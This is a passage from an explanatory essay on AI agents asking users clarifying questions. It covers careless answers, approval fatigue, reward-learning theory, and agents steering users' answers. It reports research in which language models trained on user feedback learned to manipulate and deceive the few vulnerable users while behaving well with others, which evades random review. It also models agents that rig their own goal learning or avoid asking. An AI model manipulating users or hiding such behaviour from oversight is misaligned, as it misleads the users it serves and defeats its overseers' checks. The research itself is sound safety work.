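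Random errors partly cancel out over many answers, but a habit of answering carelessly pushes the errors all in the same direction. *More than just noise*, a paper on surveys, defines careless responding as failing to read or properly process the questions, and argues that it affects the data systematically.

### Why people settle for a poor answer

In 1991 the survey researcher Jon Krosnick argued that when a question takes real mental effort to answer well, some people settle for a merely acceptable answer, a habit he called *satisficing*. They may search their memory half-heartedly, or not at all. The shortcuts he listed include choosing the first option that seems reasonable, agreeing with whatever the question asserts, favouring the status quo, giving everything the same rating, saying "don't know", and picking an answer at random.

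Most of these have an obvious counterpart in conversations with an agent. Users tend to agree when asked "I'll delete the duplicates, OK?", and those who toss a mental coin make random errors. Answering "don't know" does the least damage, because it should barely change the agent's probabilities.

*Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode to health services research* summarises Krosnick's three influences on satisficing as the respondent's ability and motivation and the difficulty of the task. The evidence on motivation mostly concerns interest in the topic. *Personality and Survey Satisficing* describes several studies in which less interested people said "don't know" more often, and one in which people more interested in politics took longer to answer political questions.

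This is mildly encouraging for clarifying questions. Someone whose own files are at stake has more reason to think than someone filling in a survey for a stranger. But a long technical question in the middle of other work is harder to answer, and the user may want above all for it to go away. (Users who lack the knowledge to answer have a different problem, which extra attention won't solve.)

### How often users answer wrongly

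Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, measured error rates in a shopping task. Participants read a product description, which then disappeared from the screen. To find the product again, they answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" to questions about whether particular features were relevant to it. The system used the actual answers of 48 participants, but for another 53 it used the correct answers whatever they said, without telling them.

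The first group answered correctly 73% of the time, was unsure 10% and was wrong 17%. The second group's figures were 78%, 10% and 12%. If "not sure" answers are excluded, q is about 0.81 for the first group and 0.87 for the second. In the shared drive case, asking users like these would be worth between 3 and 5 instead of 9, which is still better than guessing.

Not all of these errors were careless. Participants had to remember the product, and they almost always answered a small set of questions wrong, which suggests that those questions were confusing. But Zou and colleagues had already excluded the most careless people by hiring only crowd workers with strong records and removing those whose answers were right only about half the time.

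Wrong answers also led to more questions. The median number per product was 7 when the system used correct answers and 14 when it relied on the participants' own, and the share of people who said they stopped because they were tired rose from 14% to 34%. But the error rate stayed about the same throughout a conversation, so tired participants seem to have given up rather than carried on answering badly.

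*Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020) reports a smaller study in which users did much better, answering correctly 95% of the time and incorrectly only 1.5% of the time. There is therefore some evidence for assuming a reliability of 0.95, but that figure would have been much too high for the participants in the larger study.

### Opinions made up on the spot

Suppose the agent asks whether to keep the older or the newer copy of each duplicate. The user has never thought about it and says "newer", but might have said "older" on another day. The rate q doesn't mean much here, since the user has no settled preference for the answer to match. If the user doesn't care, either choice is harmless. But the agent may treat an offhand answer as a standing rule, or the user may care a great deal after seeing the result.

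Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued that people answer survey questions about most political issues based on whatever ideas come to mind at that moment. When interviewers ask the same people the same question again, the answers often change.

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. It argues that those ratings may not reflect real preferences, and that developers should check whether they do before deciding how to combine them. It distinguishes *non-attitudes*, where a person has no preference but answers anyway, from *constructed preferences*, which a person forms from whichever considerations come to mind.

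The direct evidence comes from small samples. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of AI conversations, the researchers found 44 cases in which one person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Because they selected cases for being inconsistent, these figures don't show how common such ratings are. The researchers also tested the effect of wording in a second collection, PluriHarms, using ratings from 100 people but only seven pairs of prompts. On the three pairs they judged equivalent in meaning, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

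Inattention might explain much of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that they varied with content and wording. This makes inattention less likely to be the whole explanation, but someone can pass an attention check and still move a slider at random when rating a greeting. Whether a user is distracted or has no preference matters to an agent mainly when it chooses a remedy, because asking the same question again later might get a better answer only if the user was distracted.

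### Careful answers followed by careless checking

Clarifying questions can also affect how closely users check the finished work. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people. Half answered two clarifying questions before an assistant gave its recommendation, and the other half got the recommendation straight away.

Each participant worked through three of six everyday scenarios, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Each scenario involved three decisions, each with a firm requirement and a preference left open. For example, one decision about the smart lock required installation within a week but left open whether to install it oneself or have someone else do it. The assistant asked about the preferences in two of the three decisions.

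The researchers had prepared the recommendations in advance. For each participant, one recommendation met every requirement and two each contained one planted violation, such as a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Those two still followed any preference the participant had just expressed. Participants could catch the mistake by checking the recommendation against the list of requirements, which stayed on the screen.

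| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Participant named the flaw when requesting changes | 38% | 30% |
| Participant later said they had noticed the flaw | 50% | 40% |

The differences in the first three rows were statistically significant, and those in the last two were not (p = 0.14 and p = 0.075). The experiment therefore shows that people who had answered questions accepted more flawed recommendations, but not that they noticed fewer flaws. Zheng and colleagues think answering questions may have a smaller effect on noticing flaws, which would take a larger sample to measure.

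Participants who had answered questions also accepted the recommendation unchanged more often when the flaw was in a part the questions had covered (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%), and they named the flaw less often (23% against 37%). People seem to have regarded installation as settled once they had told the assistant how they wanted the lock installed.

The exchange itself may have made people feel understood. They did rate the assistant's understanding of their needs higher and felt less need to double-check, although their general trust in it was no different. Alternatively, the parts of the recommendation that the questions covered may have looked right at a glance because they matched people's stated preferences. The study can't separate these explanations because answering a question always changed the recommendation too.

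The questions seem to have made participants more willing to accept recommendations in general, rather than worse at judging them. Participants accepted correct recommendations more often than flawed ones, by 24 percentage points with questions and 22 without. Whether the extra acceptance does harm depends on how much the questions improve the assistant's work. Acceptance of flawed recommendations rose from 39% to 52%, so the questions would have to reduce the number of flawed recommendations by a quarter to keep the number of accepted ones from rising. They might well do that in practice, but the researchers fixed the share of flawed recommendations at two thirds in this study. The scenarios were also imaginary, and people may examine a recommended lock more carefully when they are about to buy it.

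Relying on a final check is risky on the shared drive, because a user who has carefully answered "A" may be less inclined to read the list of duplicates before the agent deletes them, and that list would include a file under legal hold.

### What approval prompts suggest

Few studies have looked at how people answer clarifying questions from agents during real work. There is more evidence on a related kind of question, coding agents' requests for permission to run a command or change a file.

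According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run commands. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. In a more direct test, 1,053 paid testers each worked through a session in which one request had been replaced by a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them caught it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was announcing an automatic replacement for the requests. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people with their own data at risk might do better.

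Developers describe similar habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% did so. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 practitioners about permission. About a third said they had become less careful over time, and 21% approved requests by default. The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so an agent shouldn't take it as a stable preference. Both surveys relied on self-reports, and people may not admit to or notice all of their carelessness.

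These results are an imperfect analogy for clarifying questions. A permission request comes after the agent has chosen what to do, and the user can automatically answer "yes" to let the work continue. A question like "A or B?" has no such automatic answer, and either reply gets the user back to work. Users may also need technical skill to judge a command, but they can often say what they want without any. And a coding agent can ask for permission dozens of times a day, far more often than it would normally need to clarify a goal. For these reasons, 13.6% is not a sound estimate of how often people answer clarifying questions properly.

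People seem to pay more attention to questions about what the agent is trying to do. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of its permission requests, though plans may deserve rejection more often. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of respondents wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

### Asking fewer questions that users can answer

Asking fewer, better questions can reduce the demand on users' attention. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, to do this for software bug reports with missing details. They first studied which missing details did the most damage and which questions the person reporting a bug could realistically answer. Answerable questions tended to be about something the user could see or do, such as "Which Python version?" or "Share the stack trace" (the list of steps that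 led to a crash), while questions about a program's internal workings tended to be unanswerable.

Training rewarded CLARITI for specific questions that did not repeat the report, could be answered from the full report and asked about important details. The researchers then gave its questions and the replies to a separate coding agent for 250 reports.

| | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
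| No questions | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 asks | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI asks | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full report | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI got about the same result as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. For a bug that put stray spaces in a PDF, GPT-5's question was whether the spaces were explicit or came from a feature of the typesetting program, while CLARITI's was a request for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. Without the reward for answerable questions, CLARITI's success rate fell to 24.4%, hardly better than with no questions.

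The answers came from a simulated user with the full bug report, so nobody in the experiment was tired or distracted. The experiment shows that an agent can manage with fewer questions, but we can only infer that this helps with careless users. Applying the training elsewhere would also take more work, because the researchers tailored it to bug reports. A file-cleaning agent would need its own study of what matters and what its users know. An agent that asks fewer questions may also leave out the one that would have revealed an unusual requirement.

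### Asking again

Repeating a question helps against random errors if they are independent. Suppose q is 0.8. If the agent asks twice, and a third time only when the first two answers disagree, the majority is right 90% of the time. This takes 2.3 questions on average and is worth about 4.6 after subtracting the user's time, compared with 3 for asking once. If q is 0.6, no number of repetitions is worth the user's time. The errors also may not be independent. Someone who misunderstands the question will probably misunderstand it again, and repeating it then only makes the agent more confident in the wrong goal.

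To catch users who habitually choose the first option, the agent has to ask again with the options reversed. Suppose it believes that 20% of users always pick the first option and the rest are right 95% of the time. If a user answers "A" to "A or B?", the agent's confidence in A rises to only 0.90. If the same user then answers "B" to "B or A?", there is an 84% chance that the user always picks the first option.

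The second, reversed question is worth nothing to an agent that can only delete the duplicates or delete the unused files. If the two answers conflict, the agent's confidence in A returns to 0.70, and it deletes the duplicates, as it would have done without the second question. The question has value only if the agent has a third option that is better than deleting the duplicates when the answers conflict. Suppose it could move all the doubtful files to a holding folder, and this would be worth 5 under either goal. The reversed question would then be worth about 1.3, slightly more than the penalty of 1 for asking it.

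Repeating a question can also expose an opinion that the user made up on the spot, if the answer changes. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeated and reworded items for this reason, and suggest using them on a small subset of questions to limit the overhead. But repetition doesn't give the user a preference they lack, so in that case the agent would do better to show them examples or choose something that is easy to undo. Asking the same thing twice within a minute may also annoy the user, or prompt them to repeat their first answer just to be consistent.

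### Estimating how reliable a user is

An agent could instead learn how far to trust each person. With an accurate estimate of q, it would never lose by asking, on average, because it would ignore answers that were too unreliable to follow. Five test questions with known answers would separate users fairly well. Someone who is right 95% of the time has a 77% chance of getting all five right, compared with 8% for someone who is right 60% of the time. But each question subtracts 1, so the five would use up more than half of the 9 that a perfect answer is worth. Estimating q is therefore worthwhile only if the agent can use the estimate again in later tasks, or can build it from corrections the user has made anyway.

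Clues to carelessness that are easier to collect seem weak. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural variables explained little or none of the variation in how consistently people rated. In the shopking study, the share of wrong answers fell as participants took longer to reply. But right and wrong answers took nearly the same time on average (6.6 and 7.1 seconds), so an agent could learn little from the speed of a single reply. Error rates in that study also varied greatly between questions. An agent that kept a single score per user would miss this, and might blame the user for errors caused by its own confusing question.

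### Saving questions for costly choices

The agent could also settle minor matters itself and ask only when a mistake would be serious. This follows from the basic rule for when to ask, but fatigue strengthens the case, since a trivial question may lower the quality of the next answer. The decline among Anthropic's testers fits this, as does the finding by Salerno and colleagues that 77% of practitioners check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. But neither study varied the number of clarifying questions, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

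*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had set the agent to proceed without approval. The paper proposes a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. The agent interrupts the user only for sensitive access that can't be undone, such as reading a secret key. On 112 routine tasks, agents using this system succeeded as often as agents with the ordinary setup (99%) and interrupted users less.

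This replaces many small decisions with one large one at the end, when the user may be just as tired and has a longer list to read. An agent that settles minor matters without asking also makes more small mistakes, which the user then has to find and fix. The agent also has to recognise which choices have serious consequences. If it has never considered legal holds, it will treat deleting a duplicate as a minor matter and won't ask about it.

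## Agents that can steer the answers

In the previous section, the user always picked whichever option the agent happened to list first. Suppose the agent has noticed this habit, and that deleting duplicates is less work than tracking down unused files. It could list deleting duplicates first, and the user would almost certainly pick it.

*Steering* means influencing a user's answer through the choice of question, wording, timing, options or person asked. It can happen by accident and is sometimes welcome, so it helps to distinguish four cases.

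| | Example on the shared drive |
|---|---|
| Accidental influence | The agent lists the options alphabetically, and the user picks the first |
| An incentive to influence | The agent scores higher when the user says "A", whether or not it does anything to get that answer |
| Deliberate manipulation | The agent predicts that listing A first will produce the answer "A", and lists it first for that reason |
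| Teaching the user would endorse | The agent mentions that backups expire after 30 days, and the user changes the answer and is glad to have known |

An incentive to steer users' answers comes from how designers score the agent, so it can exist before the agent has influenced anyone. If loaded questions lead to higher scores, training reinforces them, even if the agent never plans or predicts their effect on users. A developer who finds no scheming in the agent's reasoning therefore can't conclude that its questions are neutral.

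### When one answer pays better than another

Suppose doing the right cleanup is still worth 10 to the agent if the goal is A, but only 4 if it is B, because finding unused files takes more work. Acting on the wrong goal still scores -20, and asking still subtracts 1. If the agent asks a neutral question and gets a true answer, its expected score is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 - 1 = 7.2.

Now suppose the agent can word the question so that every user says "A". What it expects from this loaded question depends on how it treats the reply:

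- If it takes whatever the user says as the goal, it expects 10 - 1 = 9, so it prefers the loaded question.
- If it treats the reply as evidence about a goal the user already has, an answer that every user gives is worthless. It would act on its original guess of A and expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (-20) - 1 = 0, so it prefers the neutral question.

The loaded question actually produces an average of 0, because 30% of these users wanted B. An agent that takes the reply as the goal therefore gives up a true value of 7.2 for a true value of 0, which it records as 9.

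Treating replies as evidence removes the agent's incentive to steer them, but it protects the user only if the agent knows when its wording favors a particular answer. An agent that wrongly believes its wording is neutral will still trust the reply it gets.

In *User maximization*, a 2016 entry on Arbital, a reference site that covered AI alignment, Yudkowsky pointed out that if designers tell an AI to maximise a quantity that depends partly on what the user says, they have told it to optimise the user. His example is an AI that picks whichever policy makes it most likely that the user's instructions are carried out. If the instructions are a variable in the AI's objective rather than a constant, the AI scores well by getting the user to give easier instructions.

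An agent that asks questions can't simply hold the user's instructions constant, because it doesn't yet know what they are. Its decisions have to depend on the user's answer, and the difficulty is letting the agent learn from that answer without giving it a reason to steer it.

### A child choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out when this is possible. In its main example, a child can't decide between becoming a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and takes the answer as final. Rewards come more easily to bankers, so the banker goal yields a reward of 10 and the doctor goal yields 1.

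A *world* μ, in this example, is a fact about what each parent would say if asked. A *history* h is everything the agent has done and observed, and a policy π is its way of choosing actions. A learning process gives each possible goal R a probability, P(R | h), at the end of a history. Armstrong and colleagues define two properties such a process can have:

- Learning is *uninfluenceable* if there is a rule P(R | μ), linking worlds to goals, such that P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over all worlds. The world settles the goal, and asking only helps the agent find out which world it is in.
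- Learning is *unriggable* if Σ P(h | π) e(h), summed over all histories, is the same for every policy π. Here e(h) = Σ P(R | h) R is the average of the possible goals, weighted by their probabilities after h. The same must hold from any point partway through. The agent's actions then can't push the goal in any direction on average.

Learning is *riggable* if it is not unriggable. Whether the child's learning is riggable depends on what the child believes about the parents beforehand.

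| The child's belief beforehand | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

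When the parents agree, the right career is a fact about the world that the child can learn from either of them. But a child who knows how they disagree can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask. An agent on the shared drive could likewise choose its answer if it knew that the user would say "delete" and the administrator would say "keep", and could decide which of them to ask.

The child's influence is less obvious when all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Each parent then has a 50% chance of saying "banker", so the child can't make either career more likely by choosing which parent to ask. But in one of the four possible worlds, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the child becomes certain of the banker goal while this world is still possible, so the rule would have to link this world to that goal.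 If the child asks the father and hears "doctor", the rule would have to link the same world to the doctor goal for the same reason. No rule can do both, so the goal depends partly on whom the child asks.

In a chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a reward for winning. Before the toss, it may swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The chance that the reward favours white is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still swap, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

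Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse: any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average goals, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough. The counterpart can involve odd goals. In the example with four combinations, the child in the world where both parents say "banker" would have to pursue one and a half times the banker goal minus half the doctor goal. Since the averages match, the best behaviour is also the same, so the uninfluenceable counterpart of the chess agent would lose on purpose too. Uninfluenceability keeps the agent from changing its goal, but the designers still have to link the right goal to each world.

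More strikingly, riggable learning can lead an agent to accept a certain loss on every goal. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point compared with asking the father, whichever career it ends up with. The child who knows that the mother will say "banker" still asks her, because it would score 10 - 1 = 9 as a banker and only 1 as a doctor. Yet by either goal, asking the father and then taking the same career would have scored 1 point more. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss, and that any riggable process would lead to one after some relabelling of the goals.

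### Three mistakes in a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues then trained agents on a version of the example with a 4 × 3 grid. The father stands one square from the agent's starting point, and the mother stands two squares away on the other side. Directly above the start is a pile of money worth 10 to a banker, and directly below it is a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor. Each turn subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. An agent that asks neither parent continues to give the two goals equal weight.

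The researchers defined the correct career as the one the mother would name. They compared an ordinary agent, which adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, with one that pursues whatever the mother would say.

| What the agent believes | What the ordinary agent does | Its score by its own count | Its true score | Score of the agent that follows the mother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
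| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | -0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the top row, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say, but the banker goal doesn't count for it until she has said it. It therefore spends five turns on a visit from which it learns nothing. The other agent goes straight to the money in one turn. To a user, the ordinary agent might seem to keep asking for permission it has obviously been given.

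The agent that expects to hear "doctor" is more worrying. If it doesn't ask, the banker goal keeps half its weight, and the agent scores taking the money at 0.5 × 10 - 0.1 = 4.9. If it asked the father and then fetched the stethoscope, its score would be only 0.7, so a true answer from him would lower its expected score by 4.2. An earlier section described a proof that a free, true answer never lowers an agent's expected result, but that proof assumes that the answer reveals the goal. Here the answer changes what counts as success, so a well-informed agent can score higher by not asking.

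Where all four combinations are possible, the agent consults the wrong person, the father, only because he is closer, and not because it prefers his opinion. It expects a score of 5.2, but the parents disagree half the time, and then it pursues the wrong career for a true score of -0.3. Its true average is therefore 2.45.

When the parents were certain to agree, both agents learned the same behaviour and scored 5.2. The experiments confirm that the mathematics works as described, but they do not show how often real systems behave like this, because the researchers deliberately gave the ordinary agent a faulty learning rule.

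### What the user would have said otherwise

Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, which they introduce with three instructions about an envelope. An agent told to pursue the goal written in an envelope an hour ago can't influence that goal. An agent told to pursue whatever goal the envelope will contain in an hour can choose its own goal by writing the note. The third instruction is to pursue the goal that the envelope would have contained in an hour *if nobody had switched the agent on*. Forging a note is then pointless, because a forgery contains no information about what the note would otherwise have said.

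In general, the designer picks a default policy π, and the agent's goal is the one it would have learned by following that policy:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) P(R | h), summed over all histories h

In the grid, the default was to walk straight to the mother, so her answer counted even if the agent never asked her. On the shared drive, the default might be to send the drive's owner a standard form whose wording and order of options the company chose in advance. The agent may send the form or predict the reply. It gains nothing from sending a loaded version, because its goal depends on the reply to the standard form.

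The remedy has several drawbacks. The designers must choose the default, and the agent cannot tell a good default from a bad one. If the designers had chosen the father, all the mother's answers would have been irrelevant. If the company's form happens to list duplicates first, a user who always picks the first option "would have said" A, and the agent will pursue A.

If the agent predicts the user's reply to save time instead of sending the form, a wrong prediction can go unnoticed, because nobody can observe what the user would have said. The user may never get a chance to object.

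The remedy can also exclude answers that improved because the agent told the user something useful. Suppose the agent discovers the quarterly sales script and tells the user about it, and the user then asks the agent to keep the file. If the default was a form that never mentioned scripts, the user's better-informed answer doesn't count. The designer could include explanations in the default policy, but would have to decide in advance which ones are legitimate.

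Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable process have to get much of it right before it starts, including exact definitions of words like "asking" and "parent". The researchers leave open whether a compromise could be almost unriggable but easier to change later.

### Preferences that change under influence

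The parent example is assumed to have a correct answer. Real users sometimes change their minds because of what an agent does, and it may then be unclear which of their preferences the agent should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by representing a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions as a state θ, with a separate reward function for each state. The agent's actions can move the person from one state to another.

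They say a policy influences a person if it changes how θ is likely to develop, compared with an agent that does nothing. A measure of success creates an incentive to influence if every policy that does best by that measure influences the person. Telling someone a relevant fact also counts as influence, so the definition doesn't separate teaching from manipulation.

One of their examples is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them and rates the first exposure at -100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later exposure at +100. Over three rounds the total is -100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an agent that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him. Whether Bob wants to see the material depends on whether he has already been converted.

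In an opposite example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet. If he became one, he would hate it and would rate every further day of encouragement at -10. An agent that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement counts.

| Notion of alignment | What the agent maximises | Main flaw |
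|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's rating at each moment, as given at that moment | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The rating of the whole by the person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so it converts Bob even if there is only one round |
| Initial reward | The rating by the person at the start | Locks in first preferences, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The rating by the person as they would have become without the agent | Can't help people improve on that course, and can still push Derek into poetry |
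| Constrained real-time reward | The rating at each moment, but only with policies that leave the person's development unchanged | Often permits nothing except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The rating of the next step alone | Still favours clickbait, and makes the agent less capable |
| Privileged reward | The rating by whichever version of the person somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to make that judgement, and the agent can still push the person away from the chosen preferences |
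| ParetoUD | An efficient choice among policies that every version of the person prefers to inaction | May permit nothing except inaction, as with Bob |

Six of these can reward unwanted influence. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid it by forbidding so much that the agent may be useless.

ParetoUD is the most promising for a file-cleaning agent, but only if users are hard to sway. Suppose the agent could bring about two versions of a user, one who has heard about the sales script and one who hasn't. Both would rather have the duplicates deleted, except for the file the script needs, than have no cleanup at all, so the agent may explain the script and go ahead. Now suppose the agent is persuasive enough to turn a user who wants the duplicates deleted into one who wants the unused files deleted instead. Both versions count, and each would rather have no cleanup than the one the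 other wants, so the agent may do neither. Under this rule, a more persuasive agent is allowed to do less, even if it never persuades anyone.

Examples this small make it hard to judge how much the flaws matter in practice. The researchers chose the numbers, and they point out that a different story about the same numbers can make the influence look desirable, which suggests that the mathematics alone isn't enough to identify legitimate influence. They are still cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of which self to serve.

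### Whether manipulation has a usable definition

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that the concept of manipulation is clear enough for designers to simply forbid it and so avoid choosing among the eight notions. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that people call an action manipulated when they trace its cause to somebody else's free will rather than the person's own. That intuition treats free will as if nothing caused it. An AI that models people well would see their decisions, including their deepest wishes, as the results of biology and circumstance, so it would have less and less basis for the distinction. People also tend to choose between the words "counsel" and "manipulation" according to whether they like the influence.

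Byrnes considers possible substitutes and finds none that works. Comparing what people want with what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing would seem to penalize the AI for giving true information too. Making the AI indifferent to what people end up believing would prevent it from explaining anything difficult, because a good explainer has to care whether the listener understands. Byrnes is writing about hypothetical AI built on the same principles as the human brain, and explicitly excludes language models.

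One commenter on the post defined deception without mentioning free will, as an agent saying something false or partial that predictably gives a person wrong beliefs, which the person then acts on in a way that serves the agent. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, draws a similar line between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. These definitions don't cover the agent that puts duplicates first on the list, because it hasn't said anything false or given a reason.

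Another commenter suggested leaving the line to human judgement, with the user telling the AI not to do anything the user would consider manipulative and to report borderline cases. A third objected that an AI with its own goals could look for forms of influence that the user would have rejected beforehand but wouldn't recognise as manipulation at the time. Others proposed judging a change of mind by whether the person would have considered it legitimate beforehand. Many people, for example, avoid heroin because they know that trying it would make them want more.

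The problem is easier for clarifying questions than for AI in general, because a company can require neutral wording or a random order of options without a theory of free will. Byrnes's doubts apply more strongly when the agent has to explain something first, since every explanation involves choosing which facts to include.

### How wording and training affect answers

Designers sometimes influence answers on purpose for good reasons. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied people who compared short clips of a vehicle moving round a grid. Each move lost 1 point, a coin added 1 and reaching the goal added 50. In some pairs, the vehicle scored more points in one clip but made better decisions in the other, for instance by heading for the goal without yet reaching it. A system that learns from people's choices has to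 assume which of these standards they use. If it assumes the wrong one, it can learn the wrong goal even from people who answered carefully.

The researchers tried to move people towards a chosen standard without changing the points. They displayed the relevant totals, trained people to apply the standard, or changed only the question. The displays and the training brought people's choices close to the standard. Rewording the question had a statistically significant effect only for some standards in some settings. In a follow-up, people who had to apply their training to a new task did not conform to one of the standards, possibly because the procedure was too tiring.

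So people with the same goal can give different answers depending on how a question is worded. For example, the same user of the shared drive might answer "Which cleanup would leave more space?" differently from "Which cleanup would you be less likely to regret?" However, the participants were judging clips of a game, and the researchers had designed the wordings to shift the standard they used. The experiment doesn't show how much ordinary wording affects answers about someone's own files.

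An agent could also learn to exploit such effects. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else. This behaviour is hard to catch, because a developer who reviewed the conversations of 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable user.

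The users were programs, and the models were learning to get a good rating, not a particular answer to a question. But training for ratings could still teach a model to use questions to influence users, because people in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues accepted recommendations more readily after answering clarifying questions. A company that trained its assistant on acceptance would therefore reward questions for their effect on the user, even when the assistant had nothing to learn from the replies.

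### What persuasion experiments add

Language models can change people's answers when instructed to argue. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. On a 100-point scale, champion debaters shifted people's ratings 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI shifted them a further 4.6 points. In another experiment, people gave more of a £1 bonus to charity after talking with AI than after talking with professional fundraisers.

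The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and length, they made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

A clarifying question is usually a sentence or two, which leaves little room for this kind of persuasion. That is only partly reassuring, because the restricted AI still matched the coached debaters, who moved people by 9.7 points. The restricted conversations had about six exchanges, which is longer than most clarifications but no longer than a detailed discussion of what to delete.

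Among people whom the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This matters for elections, but an agent can act on an answer straight away, for example by deleting files, before the effect fades.

Covert persuasion had much less effect in a longer experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since chatbots can't force people into such conversations. In *Where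 is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) likewise finds no evidence that the effects seen in studies have appeared in the real world.

These results are evidence against the idea that an assistant can easily change its users' opinions in passing, but they are weaker evidence about clarifying questions. The covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, whereas an agent that asks a question chooses the subject and the moment, and the user has to answer before the work can continue. The participants also already had a view on the policy, while many users have no settled view about which copy of a file to keep, and opinions formed on the spot may be easier to influence. None of these experiments tested whether an agent can change a user's answer to a question about their own task by rewording it, reordering the options or choosing a better moment to ask.

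People who change what they say don't always change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI can do what the title says, but that the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that led the most people to sign a petition. This gap doesn't protect the user of an agent, because the user only has to answer "A" for the agent to act on it.

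### Limiting the agent's influence

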